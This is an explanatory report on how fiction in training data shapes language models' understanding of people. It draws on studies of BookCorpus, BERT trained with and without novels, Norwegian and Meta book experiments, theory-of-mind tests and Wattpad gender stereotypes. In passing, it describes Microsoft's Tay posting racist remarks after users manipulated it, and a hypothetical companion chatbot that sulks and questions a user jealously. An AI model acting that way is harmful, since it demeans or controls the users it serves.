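# Learning about people from human culture: can a machine gain the insight without the distortions?

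## The question and the background it needs

Large language models are the programs behind ChatGPT and similar AI assistants. They learn to write by predicting words in an enormous body of human text. Most of what they can tell a user about what people want, what hurts them, and how they make up after a quarrel comes from the same text. Much of it is fiction. Novels describe motives and feelings more fully than news reports or encyclopedias do, but they also often present jealousy as proof of love and a refusal to take no for an answer as romance. Developers want a model to gain the insight into people without the distortions, but it is not obvious that a model can learn one without the other.

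The problem briefly drew public attention in May 2016, six years before ChatGPT, when BuzzFeed News reported that Google was training a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples) on romance novels.

### Google's romance novels

ITPro's *Google has been reading romance novels to its AI* reports that Andrew Dai, a software engineer, led the project with Oriol Vinyals. Dai thought that Google's products sounded stiff. CBS News' *Why Google's artificial intelligence is devouring romance novels* quotes him telling BuzzFeed News, "In the Google app, the responses are very factual." He hoped for "a more varied tone, or style, or register." He also had in mind Smart Reply, which offered users of Google's Inbox email program three ready-made answers. In an email to The Verge, which Guess quoted on Dataversity, he compared the aim to asking a friend what to do on holiday instead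 of ringing the visitor centre.

He chose romance because the plots are nearly all the same: "Girl falls in love with boy, boy falls in love with a different girl," as Android Authority quotes him. If thousands of books share one plot, they differ mostly in wording, so a network can compare sentences across them to learn several ways of expressing one idea. This is a sensible way to learn paraphrase, but the same repetition makes the books a poor sample of love affairs, because the network is also trained on that one plot thousands of times.

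A commenter on the e-book site TeleRead, apparently a reader, joked that Google's project of training its AI on romance novels would end in a love triangle between the assistants of Google, Apple and Microsoft. Love triangles always happen in romance novels, the commenter reasoned, so Google was "basically training their AI to assume that's the way humans naturally interact." Matt Langione wrote in a JSTOR Daily essay, reproduced in part in Climateer Investing's *Google Is Making Its AI Read Romance Novels* (2016), that this sort of humour crowded out serious comment. Google assured reporters that the project would bring nothing lurid into its products, according to NPR's *Google Feeds Its AI Engine Formulaic Romance Novels To Improve Emotional Intelligence*.

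A sober version of the commenter's fear appeared before the end of the year. Researchers had found gender bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language programs of the time used to represent how words relate to one another. MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Silicon Valley's Sexist Algorithms* (2016) raised the possibility of harm in job searches. Romance novels were not the source of this bias. The finding matters because the programs learned assumptions about men and women along with the vocabulary, although nobody had set out to teach them any.

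In *I want to talk to you* (2016), Quartz traced the romance novels to *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (Bowman, Vilnis, Vinyals, Dai and colleagues, 2015), a paper that Google's team had just presented at a machine-learning conference. The work was much more modest than the headlines suggested. The team trained a network on some 80 million sentences from about 12,000 e-books, "mostly fiction." The network processed each sentence separately, never a whole conversation or even a paragraph.

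The network has two halves. An encoder turns a sentence into a short list of numbers, its code, and a decoder tries to rebuild the sentence from the code. Earlier systems of this type, known as autoencoders, could manage that much, but the codes lying between those of two real sentences decoded into rubbish. Partway between a sentence about buying groceries and another about a favourite animal, Bowman and colleagues got "horses are to buy any groceries." Their own version, a variational autoencoder, gives each sentence a small region of codes instead of a single point. For a sentence *x* with code *z*, training pushes up the quantity

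$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The term before the minus sign grows as the decoder assigns the correct sentence a higher probability. The term after it is a penalty that grows as the encoder's regions *q* drift away from a standard bell-shaped distribution *p(z)*. The penalty packs the regions together with few gaps between them. Moving in a straight line from one code to another and decoding at each step therefore produces a grammatical sentence nearly every time. Quartz compared the results to bad teen poetry. One sequence starts at "i want to talk to you" and reaches "she didn't want to be with him" four steps later.

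The team also had the network fill in the last fifth of unfinished sentences, then trained two detectors to tell the completed sentences from real ones. The better detector was right about 86% of the time, compared with 89% for endings from a conventional language model. The new method therefore helped, but its endings were still easy to spot. On a standard test of word prediction, the new network did slightly worse than the conventional one, which Bowman and colleagues report as a negative result.

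The paper provides almost no evidence about whether a machine can learn about people from novels, and its authors never claimed it did. They did not test whether the network could hold a conversation or understand feelings or motives. They also did not train a second network without the romance novels, so we can't tell what those books contributed. If anything, their findings about the codes are discouraging, because the codes hold mostly grammatical information, such as the number of words and the parts of speech. "The pain was unbearable" and "the thought made me smile" can end up with similar codes, and a system that groups them together has learned very little about pain.

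One remark in the appendix does bear on the commenter's joke. The topics of the generated sentences "are often rather dramatic" because the training text was fiction, including romance. Even this small network had picked up the emotional tone of its books. For example, one walk includes "i wanted to kill him" and "i started to cry" within two lines.

### From text predictor to assistant

Today's systems are larger than the 2016 network, and developers modify them further after the initial training, but they still start by learning to predict words. Roland and So (2026), in *Generative AI & Fictionality*, explain the idea with the opening of *Moby-Dick*. The oldest language models, which go back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s, would count how often "me" follows "Call" in some collection of writing and how often "Ishmael" follows "me," then turn the counts into probabilities. A large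 language model instead uses a neural network, which can estimate the probability of the next word from a very long stretch of preceding text and can handle sequences it has not encountered before.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to make these predictions across a vast body of text. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. A base model will complete a half-written love letter, and it will most likely follow a page of threats with more threats. It has no settled manner and no particular tendency to be kind to the user.

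Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant whose manner and limits are chosen by its developers. They typically train the model further on examples of good answers, then reward the kinds of answer that human or automated judges prefer. Post-training uses far less text than pretraining, and it starts from a model that has already learned a great deal about how people talk and behave.

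A persona is a character, with its traits and habits, that a model can speak and act as. Examples include the polite assistant, a villain that a user requests for a short story, and the devoted boyfriend on a companion chatbot, a product that plays a friend or romantic partner over many conversations. Models can take on so many characters because they learned from so many in pretraining, a large number of them from novels.

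### How much fiction goes in

Google took the novels in the 2016 experiment from BookCorpus, a collection that Zhu, Kiros and colleagues at the University of Toronto and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had assembled for *Aligning Books and Movies* (2015). By their count, 2,865 of its 11,038 books were romance novels, the same figure that the newspapers printed. Romance therefore made up about a quarter of the training books, which also included 1,479 fantasy novels and 786 works of science fiction that were not in the headlines.

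Zhu and colleagues wanted the books to match film scenes with passages in the novels they were adapted from. The film shows how a scene looks, and the novel adds what the people in it intend. Zhu and colleagues open their paper by saying that a truly intelligent machine would need to understand why people act as they do, predict what they will do next, "and even try to empathize with them." That ambition is closer to the subject of this report than anything in Google's paper. The case for training on fiction begins with the fact that human motives are mostly invisible and novelists write them down.

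Nobody chose these books as a picture of how people live, though. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) re-examined the collection years later and found that many of the files were duplicates, which left at most 7,185 different books. All came from Smashwords, a site where authors publish their own e-books, and were selected because they were free and longer than 20,000 words. Romance made up 26.1% of the files, against 16.0% of all the books that Smashwords listed publicly in 2021. Another 600 files, 5.4%, were in a folder for vampires. Bandy and Vincent suspect that romance is overrepresented because self-publishing authors find "kinky" romance especially lucrative.

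Bandy and Vincent single out one novel, *The Cop and the Girl from the Coffee Shop*, which carries a notice for readers over 18 and is tagged "alpha male" and "submissive female" on Smashwords. They argue that an adult who picks up such a book knows what kind of book it is, and little harm comes of it, but someone who reads a sentence from a model trained on many books like it has no such warning. They add that this is one book, and that they had not measured how much of the collection resembles it. Their evidence establishes the skew in genre, but the effect on a model's output is their prediction.

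BookCorpus, a collection of free novels, became a foundation of the field. OpenAI trained its first GPT model on it in 2018. Google trained BERT, a model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides of them, on BookCorpus and the English Wikipedia. More than thirty language models have used BookCorpus since. Researchers liked it partly because it offered long texts with the sentences still in order. According to Roland and So, engineers also believed that fiction is rich enough to cover every sort of social situation. Roland and So describe that belief as mostly unexamined, and they examine it by comparing a BERT model trained with the novels to one trained without them.

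Later collections were far larger. Roland and So cite a count by the journalist Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic* of about 170,000 books in the training data for LLaMA, the model that Meta released in 2023. Roughly a third were fiction, which would be some 57,000 works, around eight times the number of different books in BookCorpus. The kind of fiction had also changed. BookCorpus held only what self-published writers gave away, while LLaMA's books included work by Margaret Atwood, Stephen King and Zadie Smith. Novels still made up much less than a third of LLaMA's training data as a whole, because it also included a great deal of text that did not come from books.

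There is little evidence about what the assistants people use in 2026 were trained on. Roland and So call it notoriously difficult to establish what a training set contains, and for their own 2026 paper they used Reisner's count for a model that Meta has long since replaced. They report that novels have regularly been part of training data since the first GPT and BERT, which is probably still true. Any percentage for a current commercial model would be a guess, as would any claim that romance, rather than crime or literary fiction, still dominates.

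A count of books also leaves out much of the fiction in a training set. People post stories on websites, quote novels in reviews and retell film plots in forum arguments. All of this can enter the training set as ordinary web text, and it would remain there if the books were removed.

### Describing, expecting and acting

Suppose a man in a novel reads his girlfriend's messages and waits outside her office to see whom she leaves with. She is angry for a chapter, but then she understands how much he loves her, and they marry. Training a model on this book and a few thousand like it may have three different effects. The model may become able to describe jealousy, inclined to expect it of people, or disposed to act jealously itself.

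Insight requires the ability to describe how people think and behave. A model that can do this can explain what a man who reads his girlfriend's messages is afraid of, why reading them does not calm him, and what she might feel if she found out. If a woman writes to an assistant about a partner who checks her phone, a model that cannot recognise the behaviour will serve her badly. Describing a way of thinking does not commit the model to any view of its own, just as a crime writer can get a murderer's reasoning right without coming to believe that murder is common.

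Expecting concerns the model's predictions about actual people. "Expects" is shorthand for the probability a model assigns, which depends on context. In the middle of a romance novel, a wedding may well be the right prediction, and pretraining will reward a model for making it. Distortion occurs if the model carries the same odds over to a message from a real woman whose new boyfriend has begun waiting outside her office. It may then treat his behaviour as devotion, overestimate the chance of a happy ending, and underestimate the chance of danger. A model should expect some jealousy, since people are jealous, but it can be wrong about how often jealousy occurs, in what circumstances, and with what consequences. A model can in principle keep the two contexts apart, because novels rarely look like messages from worried users, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

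Acting concerns the model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do as distinct from what it can describe. A companion chatbot might sulk when a user mentions an evening with friends, and ask who else was there. Its picture of people may still be accurate. If asked, it might say that such questions are controlling and that most people dislike them, and still ask them. The harm also depends on whom the behaviour is aimed at. A jealous speech harms nobody in a story the user has requested, but it may harm her if a persona she talks to every night directs it at her.

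Describing people and predicting them overlap somewhat. Explaining why a jealous man reads his girlfriend's messages involves a small prediction about jealous men, and a model whose predictions were wrong everywhere would not describe people well for long. A novel mostly offers conditional knowledge, showing what goes on inside a man if he is jealous. It is a much worse guide to how many men are jealous or how their girlfriends generally respond. A writer can be exact about the jealous man's inner life and quite careless about those general patterns, and the carelessness may make the book better.

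The coverage in 2016 did not separate description, expectations and conduct. Dai wanted a program that could catch the nuance of a question and answer in a friendlier tone. The commenter on TeleRead worried about what the program would come to expect of human beings. CBS News brought up a failure of conduct by Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began to post racist and lewd remarks on Twitter after malicious users manipulated it. Each problem needs its own test, because a model may pass any one of the tests and fail the others. A quiz about characters' feelings can measure description. Checking expectations requires comparing a model's estimates with facts about real people, and checking conduct requires watching what the model does to a user, preferably over a long conversation.

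## What novels teach a language model about people

To find out what novels contribute to a language model, Roland and So trained two models and studied the difference between them. They decided against training a single model on novels alone because it would spend much of its training on how English works, which it could learn from an encyclopedia.

### Two models, one of them without novels

Both are copies of BERT, the fill-in-the-blank model that Google released in 2018, and both were trained on two billion words. One model's text came entirely from Wikipedia. The other's included 1.5 billion words from Wikipedia and 500 million from novels, which Roland and So had downloaded from Smashwords to recreate BookCorpus. Google had used roughly the same mixture for the original BERT. The settings were otherwise identical, so a difference between the models should come from the novels or from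 the Wikipedia articles they replaced.

Before training, Roland and So held back a tenth of the articles and a tenth of the novels. They drew 100-word passages from each, hid one word at a time, and recorded which word each model ranked as most likely. In the invented example "Anna lent Peter her car because ___ had missed the bus," both "she" and "he" are grammatical, so a model that ranks "he" first has learned something about why people lend each other cars. Most blanks can be filled with much less knowledge. In "___ closed her eyes," the word "her" is enough to show that the answer is "she."

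On the Wikipedia passages, the model without novels guessed 65% of the hidden words correctly, and the model with novels guessed 63%. On passages from novels that neither had seen, the model without novels got 54% right and the model with novels got 66%.

Accuracy counts only the top guess, so a model gets no credit for ranking the correct word a close second. Roland and So therefore also calculated how much probability each model gave to the correct word, using the standard measure of loss:

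$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid \text{the rest of the passage})$$

Here *w* is a hidden word and *N* is the number of words hidden. A lower loss is better. On the unseen novels, the loss was 2.38 for the model without novels and 1.66 for the model with them. Roland and So divide the difference by ln 2 to convert it into bits, and get a gain of 1.03 bits per word.

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A gain of one bit per word means that the model with novels typically gave the correct word twice as much probability. The two losses correspond to average probabilities of about 19% with novels and 9% without. The model without novels was as uncertain as someone choosing blindly among eleven words, and the model with novels as someone choosing among five. Researchers call this number perplexity. By the same arithmetic,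 the model with novels did worse on Wikipedia by less than a quarter of a bit per word.

That is a big improvement, but much of it may have nothing to do with people. Any model trained on novels will predict novels better, if only because it has learned to predict quotation marks and "he said." Roland and So's model would have improved on recipes in the same way if they had trained it on cookbooks.

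### The words that improved

The model with novels had a quarter less of Wikipedia to learn from and did slightly worse there overall than the other model, but it did reliably better on a couple of dozen words. Eight of these are pronouns for people: "you," "your," "she," "her," "herself," "he," "him" and "them." The list also includes "know," "want," "eyes," "say," "asks," "could," "would" and "something."

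A pronoun usually refers to somebody the text has already introduced, so predicting it well involves tracking who is present. But the model with novels did worse on names, and "Michelle" and "Ronnie" were among the five words on which it fell furthest behind. This makes sense, because the names in an encyclopedia mostly belong to particular people, and a novel about a different Michelle doesn't help predict them. Roland and So conclude that fiction improved the model's grasp of how a person persists through a text, whoever that person is.

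"Know" and "want" are basic words for what goes on in a mind, and "could" and "would" describe things that have not happened. Anyone predicting what another person will do needs all four. Roland and So add that "wouldn't" and "couldn't" appear in their Wikipedia passages only inside quotation marks, which suggests to them that the model learned this kind of reasoning from people talking to each other.

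None of this establishes that the model can follow intentions. Novels are full of pronouns, and the gain may simply come from more practice with them. Within 100 words, a model can often choose between "he" and "she" by copying the nearest pronoun. The list of improved words also includes "scorer," "eldest" and the pound sign, which don't suggest social insight. To test for intentions, Roland and So would have had to change what a character wants, leave the rest of the passage alone, and see whether the predictions changed. Their narrower result is that novels help a model predict the words people use about one another, even in text that is not fiction.

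Roland and So also had the models write. BERT is not built to generate text, so they hid random words and had the model refill them, hundreds of times, until a new sentence emerged. They read a sample of fifty. About half of the sentences from the model trained without novels sounded to them like a "gentleman scientist" with an interest in state policy, and the rest like a database of bands and hockey matches. When the training text included novels, about half the sentences contained dialogue, and another quarter described what characters were thinking or doing. "Wait. Our man died?" one character asks on hearing the news. Roland and So read this as someone revising a belief on the spot, but the sentence alone can't show that, since it may equally be a stock line from thrillers, where characters often repeat bad news they have just heard.

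### The scenes where fiction made the most difference

Next Roland and So ranked the passages from the unseen novels by how much better the model with novels predicted them. They kept the top passage by each author and stopped at fifty authors. Each of the fifty passages has more than one character, and nearly all come from a turning point in the story, such as a first meeting, a fight, the discovery of a clue or a sexual climax.

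In Christina Tetreault's romance *The Courage to Love*, Mia is in hospital and tells Sean to go and get some rest. He clenches his jaw, "a telltale sign he wanted to argue," but he gives in. Tetreault describes both the outward sign and the wish behind it, from Mia's point of view as she reads his face. Encyclopedias hardly ever do this. If fiction teaches a model to read people, it probably does so through a great many sentences like this one.

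The scene also serves the romance. Roland and So point out that Sean's "alpha masculinity" came out as aggression earlier in the book and is now fierce protectiveness. BERT processes a few hundred words at a time, so it could not have connected this chapter with the earlier ones. It could still have learned from thousands of such chapters that a clenched jaw is a sign that a man cares. A developer could not easily remove this doubtful observation and keep the useful one, because both come in the same paragraph.

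Nearly every passage includes at least one man and one woman, with slightly more men overall. Roland and So think the important feature is how the men and women "exert force or power over each other" in moments of crisis. In an erotic passage they quote, for example, the narrator obeys an order. They don't say how many passages fit this description, so their claim is best read as a critical interpretation of fifty extracts, and other readers might see tenderness in some of them instead of power.

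Clichés may be another reason these scenes ranked highest. A passage scores highly if it is easy to predict for a model trained on novels and hard for one that isn't. Clichés fit that description because characters in popular fiction clench their jaws and roll their eyes in much the same words from book to book, most often at the big moments. The ranking may therefore have picked out the most formulaic writing about people, which is not necessarily the writing that taught the model most about them. Fifty passages out of 50,000 is also an extreme selection.

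The models are also old. BERT cannot hold a conversation, and these copies had no post-training. Roland and So chose BERT because they see it as the point in the history of modern AI where fiction and nonfiction collided. But it has only about 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns, and far larger models may use the same books differently.

### Adding books to larger models

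Norway has run the most careful public experiment on a larger scale. Publishers there wanted payment for books used in training, and the government asked the National Library to find out what the books were worth. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The researchers first trained a model with seven billion parameters on text that contained no restricted books or newspapers. Then they made nine variants, giving each the same amount of further training on a different set of added texts. The fiction variant drew on 117,319 books with 5.3 billion words, about ten times as much fiction as Roland and So used.

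Fiction was the only addition that lowered the model's average score, by 1.40%. Nonfiction books raised it by 3.22% and newspapers by 6.37%. But the average covers skills as different as translation and summarising, so the separate scores, each on a scale of 0 to 100, are more useful here.

| Skill | Before | With fiction | With nonfiction | With newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 69.5 | 74.2 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
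| Fairness and truthfulness | 53.5 | 48.0 | 56.5 | 48.0 |
| Reading comprehension | 38.0 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.3 |
| World knowledge | 41.1 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 41.6 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 39.9 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 37.8 |
| Norwegian language | 38.3 | 41.2 | 52.5 | 58.2 |
| Summarisation | 32.5 | 28.4 | 29.5 | 29.3 |
| Translation | 41.6 | 37.3 | 38.9 | 52.9 |
| Variation and readability | 59.7 | 64.3 | 60.1 | 60.9 |

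None of these tests measures theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or intends. The closest are sentiment analysis, in which the model decides whether a review is favourable, and commonsense reasoning about everyday life. Fiction helped with sentiment, but nonfiction and newspapers helped more. On commonsense reasoning, fiction helped slightly more than either, beating nonfiction by less than a point. A variant trained on all the books, both fiction and nonfiction, scored 39.6, a little below the starting model. Since each kind of book helped by itself but the combination did not, the differences are probably too small to trust.

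Fiction lowered the model's score for fairness and truthfulness, which combines a test for social bias with questions about common misconceptions, by more than five points. Newspapers lowered it by almost exactly as much, so the drop can't be attributed to invention, even though it looks like evidence that novels distort a model's picture of the world. Repetition may have contributed. Every variant had the same amount of extra training, and there was much less fiction than nonfiction, so the model must have been trained on the novels more times. De la Rosa and colleagues say that fiction needs new tests, for such things as understanding a plot.

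Meta obtained a more favorable result for fiction, which became public through a copyright lawsuit. *Inside Meta's secret experiments that improve its AI models* (2025), newscontroller's repost of a Business Insider article, describes two experiments in which Meta replaced part of a Llama model's training text with pirated books. The model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose by 4.5% with science, technology and fiction books, and by 6% with fiction alone. However, BoolQ includes a question about whether elves and humans can mate in *The Lord of the Rings*. Novels will help a model answer that, but knowing the answer does little to help it advise someone whose partner has stopped speaking to them.

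Gains also reached 5.5% on SIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that books improve a large model's social judgement. However, it is unclear whether the fiction-only run produced the gain, and the figure comes from an internal document made public as a court exhibit. It deserves some weight, but much less than a published experiment with the same result.

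Meta's engineers seem to have wanted books for reasons other than social skill. One employee wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books," according to *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The judge explains that books are well written and stay coherent over a long stretch, which helps a model to use more text at once. In *Stacked from One* (2026), models had higher perplexity when their further training left out Books3, a large collection of pirated books. The researchers similarly suspect that these models missed out on the quality and order of professional writing. Books3 mixes novels with nonfiction, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of fiction.

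Researchers can also look for the influence of books by testing finished models on particular titles. *Cloze Encounters* compares how GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models do on books inside and outside Books3. The models have to fill in a character's name missing from a passage. In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, Sag objects that other researchers had already used this exact task to show which books a model has memorised. He is surely right that it is a poor measure of general ability, since a model can supply the name Heathcliff without understanding anything about his character.

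All these experiments also share a difficulty that *Rewriting History* (2025) found with plain facts. The study added or removed training documents relevant to a given fact, which usually helped or hindered learning, as expected. But adding documents did not guarantee that the model learned the fact, and removing them did not always prevent it. Knowledge about people should be even harder to add or remove cleanly. A search can find documents that mention a country's capital, whereas jealousy appears in novels, advice columns, court reports and arguments about football.

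### How well current models read people

Researchers have tested theory of mind in existing models many times, but without controlling what the models were trained on. In the classic task, designed for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. A child who says Sally will look in the basket understands that Sally's belief is out of date.

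Researchers once thought language models might acquire this ability as a by-product of learning language on a large scale. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, recounts that others quickly contested the strong form of that claim. Tests in 2022 indicated that the ability had not emerged by itself. By 2023 a newer model, GPT-4, was giving human-like answers on many of the tasks in BigToM, a large set of automatically generated stories, though *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes its performance as far from consistent.

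Since then, results have usually been inconsistent. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), which proposes a new test, cites both "LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks" and "Large language models fail on trivial alterations to theory-of-mind tasks." Both titles can be accurate. The story of Sally and Anne is all over the internet, so a model can repeat the answer without working anything out. If the box is made of glass, Sally will see the marble as soon as she walks in, and a model that still says she will look in the basket has recognised the puzzle without considering what she can see.

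ExploreToM, which Sclar and colleagues published in 2024, avoids familiar puzzles by automatically searching for new stories that are hard for models. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B did only slightly better than chance on them. Because the search selects for failures, the scores do not represent how these models would handle an ordinary conversation. Further training on similar stories raised accuracy by around 27 percentage points. The models could evidently learn to keep track of who believes what, but their original training had not taught them to do it dependably.

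Another test in the same survey has models play characters and write down each character's thoughts before the character speaks. It covers beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge, as well as what one character thinks another is thinking. Strong models still did worse than people, especially when a character believed something false.

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) is probably the broadest recent test. It has more than 8,000 questions of 46 types, in two languages, all checked by a group of 49 people. The researchers tested 22 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and found large differences in performance and some types of question that remained difficult. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1, and its successors may well do better. Even so, a single overall grade for "theory of mind" would be misleading, because a model can be excellent at one of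 the 46 types and poor at another.

Some of the improvement also has little to do with reading material. The claim in the title of *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) is plausible, because a model that works through a problem before answering can list who was in the room when the marble moved. Models learn to work this way largely in post-training.

### Fiction, or text of any kind

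The theoretical case for fiction is good. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) argues that novels trace how characters' feelings lead to actions, and how those actions lead to social losses. Biographies often favour one person's perspective, while a novel can move between several people who are hiding things from one another. Its characters often find out late that they have misunderstood a relationship. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth Bennet takes about half the book to discover that she has misjudged Mr Darcy. It is hard to think of another kind of writing that shows in such detail how someone misjudges a person and then corrects the mistake.

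If this is why novels are valuable, the experiments have barely tested it. Roland and So's passages were 100 words long. The Norwegian models processed at most 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, or a few pages. Splitting *Pride and Prejudice* into pieces that short puts Elizabeth's contempt in one piece and her remorse in another, with nothing to connect them. Today's models can process much longer texts, so they could in principle learn more from a whole novel than these results suggest.

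Wikipedia is about the weakest baseline Roland and So could have chosen for fiction. It contains little conversation and few private feelings, so almost any informal writing would have improved on it. Early in their paper, they ask how the effect of novels compares with that of newspapers and Reddit, but their experiment includes neither. A model trained on Wikipedia and 500 million words of posts seeking relationship advice might have improved just as much on "she," "know" and "want." The Norwegian study, which did compare fiction with other kinds of writing, found no clear advantage for fiction on anything close to social understanding.

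The ExploreToM result is also a reason not to give novels too much credit. According to the court's ruling, Meta added its downloaded books to the data for the Llama models, so Llama-3.1-70B had very probably trained on a lot of fiction before it scored close to chance. Training on a comparatively narrow set of exercises then taught it to track beliefs, which the novels had not done. Those exercises were stories too, so stories may be a good way to teach belief tracking, even if published novels are inefficient because they rarely spell out which characters know where an object is.

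Post-training makes it even harder to trace a model's skills to particular texts. The Norwegian team took two of their models, one trained with the restricted books and newspapers and one without, and trained both on nearly 5,000 written instructions with sample answers. This cut the lead of the model with the extra text from about 28 points to about 13 on the summed score for all nine skills. If a few thousand examples can close about half of such a gap, nobody can tell from the behavior of a 2026 assistant how much of its tact came from novels.

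Fiction probably improves how a model handles people in conversation. The pronoun results and Meta's SIQA figure are both weak evidence for this. There is no good evidence that a model needs fiction for theory of mind, or that other text about people could not replace it. Testing this would mean training a large model with novels and again with the same quantity of letters, interviews and forum posts, then giving both versions the same tests of belief and social judgement. The Norwegian team's fiction variant took about 7,500 hours of processor time, a trivial amount for a large AI company. One Meta engineer mentioned running more than 100 experiments of this general kind while developing Llama models, according to the article that newscontroller reposted. Meta does not publish the results, and Nick Vincent, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, says in the same article that other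 companies keep theirs private too.

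## How stories misrepresent ordinary life

A model can learn about people from fiction only to the extent that fictional characters behave like real people. In 2016, researchers at Stanford University examined this using about 600,000 stories from Wattpad, a website where mostly amateur writers share their fiction. The stories contain 1.8 billion words by more than 500,000 writers. One of the two resulting papers describes fictional lives as a surprisingly accurate record of everyday activity. In the other, the researchers report traditional gender stereotypes in nearly every kind of story. The findings are compatible because the first concerns things like coffee and car doors, and the second concerns how writers portray men and women.

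### Everyday behaviour

Fast, McGrath and colleagues (2016), in *Augur*, wanted to build devices that could guess what their owners were doing. A phone should stay silent during a serious conversation, for example, but no programmer can list every such situation by hand. The researchers turned to fiction because characters spend much of their time on dull things, such as switching on lights, answering messages and buckling seat belts. Over millions of words, these habits far outnumber dramatic events such as sword fights.

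The Augur system works mostly by counting. It picks out verb phrases with a human subject, such as "he opens the fridge," and records which objects appear within 50 words of each one. It then calculates how much more often an activity and an object occur together than they would by chance. The system connects 54,075 activities with 13,843 objects and places. If a camera detects a plate, a steak and some broccoli, Augur's suggestions include "fill plate" and "eat food." For someone who has just woken up, they include wanting breakfast and making coffee.

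Other predictions are more theatrical. When someone gets a call and curses, Augur's top prediction is that they will throw the phone, ahead of ignoring the call or answering it.

To find out how much fiction had skewed Augur, the researchers drew 100 objects at random and took the ten activities it linked most closely to each. They asked five online workers per object to imagine a random person near it 100 times and estimate how often that person would do each activity. They treated the average of the five answers as the true distribution. For 84% of the activities, Augur's estimate fell within 4 percentage points of that average. Its mean error was 12.46%, compared with 6.47% for the individual workers.

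The 84% is less impressive than it sounds. Ten activities share 100 points, so most get only a few points each, and an estimate near zero will often be close enough. If 84% of Augur's errors are no larger than 4 points and the mean is still 12.46, the remaining errors must average at least 57 points. The comparison with individual workers also slightly favors the workers, because each worker's own answer made up a fifth of the average it was measured against. Measured against the average of the other four, an individual's error would have been about 8.1%, still well below Augur's.

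Most of the large errors had little to do with drama. Given a clock, Augur put nearly all its weight on "look," while the workers preferred "check time." A person who checks the time also looks at the clock, so the two answers describe much the same behaviour. Drama did cause some errors. Augur expected cats to spend nearly all their time hissing, presumably because writers have little reason to mention a sleeping cat.

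Fast and colleagues suggest that fiction departs from life mainly in its plots and situations, and much less in small actions. Characters may be tried for murder far more often than real people are, but in court they sit down and answer questions like anybody else. By this account, novels would give a language model fairly good information about how people behave while waiting for a reply to a love letter, but poor information about how often the reply is yes.

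The study supports the part about small actions better than the part about plots, which the researchers did not measure. Its benchmark was also five people's guesses about what people do around things like clocks and cats, rather than observations of real behaviour. In a separate trial, a volunteer wore a camera for two hours while she walked, shopped, drove and ate. Augur detected 96% of the activities present in the images, and 71% of its detections were correct. Some of its mistakes came from fiction. It tended to predict sitting whenever a tree came into view, and the researchers remark that real people probably sit under trees less often than characters do.

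None of these tests involved a relationship, and we can't learn from random objects like clocks and pianos whether fictional jealousy resembles the real kind. A clenched jaw in a romance counts as a small action, but its meaning depends on the situation, and fiction is least reliable about situations.

### Men and women in the same stories

In *Shirtless and Dangerous*, Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein (2016) asked whether amateur writers would abandon old stereotypes when no publisher told them what sells. They extracted 42 million actions by characters called "he" or "she," and 4.3 million adjectives describing male or female characters. Online workers sorted the 2,000 most common verbs and adjectives into sixteen categories that earlier research had identified as stereotypes, such as "violent" and "submissive." A word entered a category if at least two of three workers thought it belonged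 there.

Male pronouns were 1.24 times as common as female ones, so the researchers adjusted for the difference. The table shows how much more often each category appeared with one sex than with the other after this adjustment. The researchers call these figures odds ratios.

| More common with men | Ratio | More common with women | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2.02 | Weak | 1.73 |
| Arrogant | 1.30 | Submissive | 1.66 |
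| Sexual | 1.22 | Childish | 1.54 |
| Active | 1.17 | Afraid | 1.46 |
| Dominant | 1.15 | Dependent | 1.43 |
| Violent | 1.10 | Hysterical | 1.25 |
| Beautiful | 1.06 | Domestic | 1.16 |
| Angry | 1.05 | Emotional | 1.03 |

Several of these differences are small. Women in the stories are much more submissive than the men, but the men are only slightly more dominant. The gap can be much larger for single words. Men are "cocky" 7.1 times as often as women and "abuse" someone 4.4 times as often.

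Stories associated men with dominance and women with submission in all twenty genres, from horror to historical fiction. Other traits had exceptions, with women more sexual than men in science fiction and adventure stories, and angrier in fantasy, teen fiction and "chick lit." Wattpad's non-fiction section also followed the pattern for dominance and submission, which suggests that writers bring these assumptions to their work even without an invented plot.

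The ratios compare male characters with female characters, not with real people, so they can't by themselves show that fiction distorts anything. Men commit most violent crime in real life, and a ratio of 1.10 may well understate the difference. Distortion is more likely in what violence leads to in the story, and in whether the violent man is also the one the heroine should marry, which a count of words within sentences cannot detect. Fast and colleagues similarly point out that the death of a woman leading a rebellion gives readers a quite different impression from the death of a beautiful, submissive victim.

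Readers' ratings give some idea of which characters people enjoyed. The researchers trained a statistical model to predict from the stereotypes alone whether a story's rating was above or below the median, and it was right 88% of the time. Sexual male characters were the strongest predictor of a high rating, followed by arrogant ones, and violent ones also predicted high ratings. Strong female characters were the strongest predictor of a low rating, closely followed by domestic male characters.

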